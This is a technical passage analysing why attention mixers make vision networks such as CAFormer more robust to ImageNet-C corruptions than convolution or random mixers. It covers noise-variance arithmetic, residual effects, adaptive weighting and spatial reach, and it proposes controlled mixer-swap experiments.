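A learned convolution can reduce noise or amplify it. A 7 by 7 filter that averages evenly cuts the noise variance to 1/49, but one that subtracts the left neighbour from the right, with weights of 1 and −1, doubles it. Kim and colleagues prove that doubling a filter's width cuts the noise to about a quarter, but only for filters that suppress fine detail. ConvFormer's filters are not constrained to do that, and its pointwise layers and activation can amplify the noise further.

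With attention, the result depends on how widely the weights are spread. Equal weights on all 196 tokens give 1/196, while putting all the weight on one token leaves the variance at 1. The weights also come from the noisy tokens themselves. If noise adds an independent normal error with variance $\tau^2$ to each similarity score, weights that should have been equal become unequal, and the output variance rises to about

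$$\frac{e^{\tau^2}}{N}$$

At $\tau = 1$, attention over 196 tokens removes only as much noise as an even average over 72 tokens. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the errors in the weights as unrelated to the errors in the values.

*Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* reports that Gaussian noise can shift the attention weights in a FAN network so much that completely different tokens receive the most attention.

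### The residual connection changes the order

The residual connection adds the input back, including its noise. The table shows the same noise after this step, assuming that normalisation leaves the features unchanged. The last column divides the noise variance by the squared strength of the shared signal, which also changes when the input is added back.

| Mixer | Noise variance after the mixer | After adding the input | Noise relative to the signal |
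|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 by 3 average | 0.11 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| PoolFormer's pooling (average minus input) | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Random mixing, 196 tokens | 0.0055 | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Attention with equal weights, 196 tokens | 0.0051 | 1.02 | 0.25 |

Random mixing removes almost all the noise within the mixer, but slightly more noise leaves the block than entered it. The block still helps because it adds a nearly clean copy of the shared signal. Pooling looks poor on its own, but it subtracts its input, which cancels the noisy input that the residual connection adds back. The result has less than half as much relative noise as with random mixing.

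Learned scales can change this order again, so even for pure noise, the mixer's formula alone doesn't determine how much a trained block passes on. If normalisation halved the features, pooling's 0.11 would become 0.33. In RandFormer's last two stages, ResScale can shrink the input that the residual connection adds back, and a factor of 0.5 would lower random mixing's 0.25 to 0.12.

### Why less noise doesn't mean a lower mCE

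Averaging works much less well when neighbouring errors resemble each other. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the average of $k$ tokens has an error variance of

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

If the errors at different positions have a correlation of 0.9, averaging over a 3 by 3 window lowers the variance only to 0.91, and averaging over 196 tokens lowers it only to 0.90. Fog changes neighbouring positions in similar ways, and JPEG compression creates errors that pixels in the same small block share. Blur has already averaged the image, so more averaging can't restore the lost detail. Even pixel noise isn't independent by the time it reaches the stages where ConvFormer and CAFormer differ, because earlier convolutions have spread it over neighbouring tokens.

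Better noise removal is unlikely to explain the whole 4.3-point gap between the S18 networks at 224 pixels. Only three of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are noise, so attention would have to lower the corruption error on each of those three by about 21.5 points to produce the gap through noise alone. For Gaussian noise, that is about 19 points of plain error. ConvNeXt-T, whose mCE is close to ConvFormer-S18's, makes only 19 more mistakes per hundred images under Gaussian noise than on clean images, so attention would have to undo nearly all the damage from noise.

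Averaging also removes signal. Any detail that varies independently from token to token shrinks by the same factor as the noise. *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* gives a useful example, in which plain averages come before the attention in a FAN network:

| Added before attention | Independent noise would fall to | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 83.9 | 46.1 |
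| 3 by 3 average | 1/9 | 83.6 | 45.6 |
| 5 by 5 average | 1/25 | 82.7 | 45.5 |

The wider average should remove far more noise, but it improves mCE by only another 0.1 points and costs 0.9 points of clean accuracy.

Even when Gaussian noise is the only corruption, the calculation predicts the direction of a change in accuracy better than its size. Kim and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five small datasets and varied the pooling layer near the input. One version kept a single value from each window, which leaves the noise variance unchanged, and another averaged the window. Averaging raised accuracy on noisy test images for all five datasets, but the gain ranged from 1.2 points on bird species to 18.4 on aircraft models. Kim and colleagues chose Gaussian noise partly because ImageNet-C mixes it with other changes, such as blur and brightness.

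### Is attention just a smoother mixer?

A more general version of the noise argument is that attention suppresses fine detail, where much of the noise lies, while convolution amplifies it. In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) split the features inside trained networks into coarse and fine patterns and found that attention layers usually weakened the fine patterns, while convolutions strengthened them. When they added noise to the images at one level of detail at a time, fine noise hurt ResNet most and coarse noise hurt the vision Transformer most.

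Benz and colleagues also find that convolution networks rely more on fine detail than vision Transformers do. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that removing this detail from images hurts convolution networks more. All of these studies compare whole architectures.

Smoothing can't explain the difference between attention and the simple mixers. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) shows mathematically that attention acts as a smoothing filter, and that residual connections and channel MLPs slow the loss of fine detail without stopping it. The softmax causes the smoothing, and RandFormer's frozen matrix also comes from a softmax, so it smooths too. If smoothing alone made a network robust, RandFormer should have a low mCE for its clean accuracy.

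If this explanation is right, CAFormer's lead should be large on noise and small on fog or contrast. The cue-decomposition test of the B36 networks partly fits, since the lead was larger on noise than on contrast. But the lead was largest on images with only the fine detail left, where a network that relies on coarse structure should struggle. The two B36 networks probably weren't matched in training, so neither result is strong evidence.

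The results at 384 pixels also fit this view poorly. Enlarging the ImageNet-C images makes the noise coarser, which should help ConvFormer and hurt CAFormer if the view is right. Instead, the gap between the two models widens, although enlarging the images also changes other things.

### Weights that adapt to the image

Attention can vary which tokens it averages depending on their content. Averaging a token on a dog's ear with other parts of the dog removes noise and keeps most of the useful signal, while averaging it with the grass behind the dog removes the signal along with the noise. A fixed filter applies the same weights in both cases.

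Park and Kim argue that the key feature of attention is this dependence on the image, rather than its ability to mix distant tokens. They describe attention as a form of smoothing that gives similar tokens more weight.

In a related argument about grouping, Zhou and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, an attention layer has the same form as one step of an algorithm that sorts tokens into clusters and discards what isn't needed to recover the clean signal. They also fed Gaussian noise into trained networks and measured how its size changed from block to block. The noise shrank steadily through the attention blocks of ViT-S. In ResNet-50 it shrank where the network reduced the resolution of its feature grid, but hardly changed across the ordinary convolution blocks. This fits the theory, but the two networks differ in much more than their mixers.

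The benefit depends on how well attention can tell useful tokens from useless ones. Brothers (2025), in *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs*, analyses this for the last step of a Transformer, which combines all its output tokens into one vector. Take the simplest case, with $k$ useful tokens out of $N$, and suppose every useful token scores $M$ higher than every useless one. The useless tokens then receive a share of the weight equal to

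$$\frac{N-k}{k\,e^{M}+N-k}$$

With 50 useful tokens out of 196, a plain average ($M = 0$) gives the useless ones 74% of the weight. A margin of 3 lowers that to 13%. Corruption that blurs the difference between the two groups would shrink the margin and bring attention closer to a plain average. The analysis concerns irrelevant tokens at the end of a network, so it shows what adaptive weights can do in principle but is weak evidence of how CAFormer handles fog.

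Adaptive weights should help most when only part of an image is damaged. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) finds that vision Transformers are more robust than convolution networks to naturally corrupted patches, and attributes this to attention ignoring those patches. Deliberate attacks can exploit the same flexibility by drawing attention towards a patch. Most ImageNet-C corruptions affect the whole image, so few clean tokens remain for attention to use. If ignoring damaged patches is the main benefit, CAFormer's lead should be largest on uneven corruptions such as frost and snow.

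### Global reach late in the network

The other explanation is that attention can compare distant parts of an object directly. If noise hides a dog's face, the legs and tail may still identify the dog. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) similarly suggests that attention improves robustness by helping a network learn how parts of an image relate.

Zhou and colleagues argue that Swin-T has a higher mCE than their ViT-S (59.6 against 56.2), despite better clean accuracy, because its attention has a shorter reach. The softmax must distribute all its weight within a small window, even when nothing there is useful. They also argue that global attention is more robust than modern convolution networks, because DeiT-S retains 72.7% of its clean accuracy on ImageNet-C and ConvNeXt-T retains 72.0%. The difference is small, and ConvNeXt-T still classifies more of the corrupted images correctly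 (59.1% against 58.1%).

In the most direct test of reach, Park and Kim limited a vision Transformer's attention to windows of different sizes on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. With an 8 by 8 grid, 5 by 5 windows gave better clean accuracy than attention over the whole grid, which is good evidence that global reach isn't necessary for accuracy, at least on a small dataset. But 5 by 5 windows were much more robust to corruption than 3 by 3 windows, although their clean accuracy was about the same. Some extra reach seems to help with corruption, even if reaching the whole grid doesn't.

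The reach explanation also fits the wider gap between ConvFormer and CAFormer at 384 pixels, where ConvFormer's filters cover a smaller share of the image. But larger images don't always help models with global attention. Kim and colleagues list 12 pairs of vision Transformers that differ in image size. The larger size improved clean accuracy in every pair but lowered accuracy under Gaussian noise in nine.

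### What each swap could separate

The table sorts the possible mixers for the last two stages by these two properties. The mCEs are for ImageNet-1K training at 224 pixels.

| Mixer | Weights depend on the image | Reach in one block | Published mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | no | 3 by 3 | none found |
| Convolution (ConvFormer) | no | 7 by 7 | 46.3 to 51.7 |
| Random mixing (RandFormer) | no | whole grid | none found |
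| Attention within windows | yes | one window | none found in this family |
| Full attention (CAFormer) | yes | whole grid | 42.6 to 47.4 |

RandFormer has global reach without adaptive weights, so measuring its mCE could help separate the two explanations. A fair test would put each mixer into the last two stages of CAFormer and keep everything else the same, including the optimiser, because the existing RandFormer and CAFormer also differ in depth, normalisation, classifier and early stages. The simple mixers would also need extra pointwise layers to match attention's parameter count.

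If adaptive weights explain the gap, attention within windows should do about as well as full attention, and random mixing should do no better than convolution. If reach explains it, attention within windows should do worse than full attention and perform closer to convolution.

But a poor result for random mixing wouldn't rule out reach as an explanation. Its weights are so even that every token receives nearly the same average of the grid, so it can't pick out a particular distant token. A learned matrix across positions, which Yu and colleagues tried in the original PoolFormer, would be a better test because it can connect specific positions while still using the same weights for every image.

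A good result would be more informative, since it would mean that a simple summary of the whole image is enough. There is some reason to expect one, because Zhou and colleagues found that squeeze-and-excitation, which also uses averages over the whole image, made ResNet-50 clearly more robust. But the scaling in squeeze-and-excitation depends on the image, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of reach either.

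Results from the polynomial networks of Wang and colleagues slightly favour adaptive weights as an explanation, because CPolyNeXt-L reaches an mCE of 42.5 with image-dependent mixing and no direct links across the whole grid.

Apart from any filtering of corruption, attention might help by flattening the loss landscape, meaning that small changes to the trained weights raise the error less. Park and Kim find that attention has this effect and credit it with improving robustness. If this explanation is right, training ConvFormer with a method that seeks flat solutions, such as sharpness-aware minimisation, should close part of the gap without changing the mixer.
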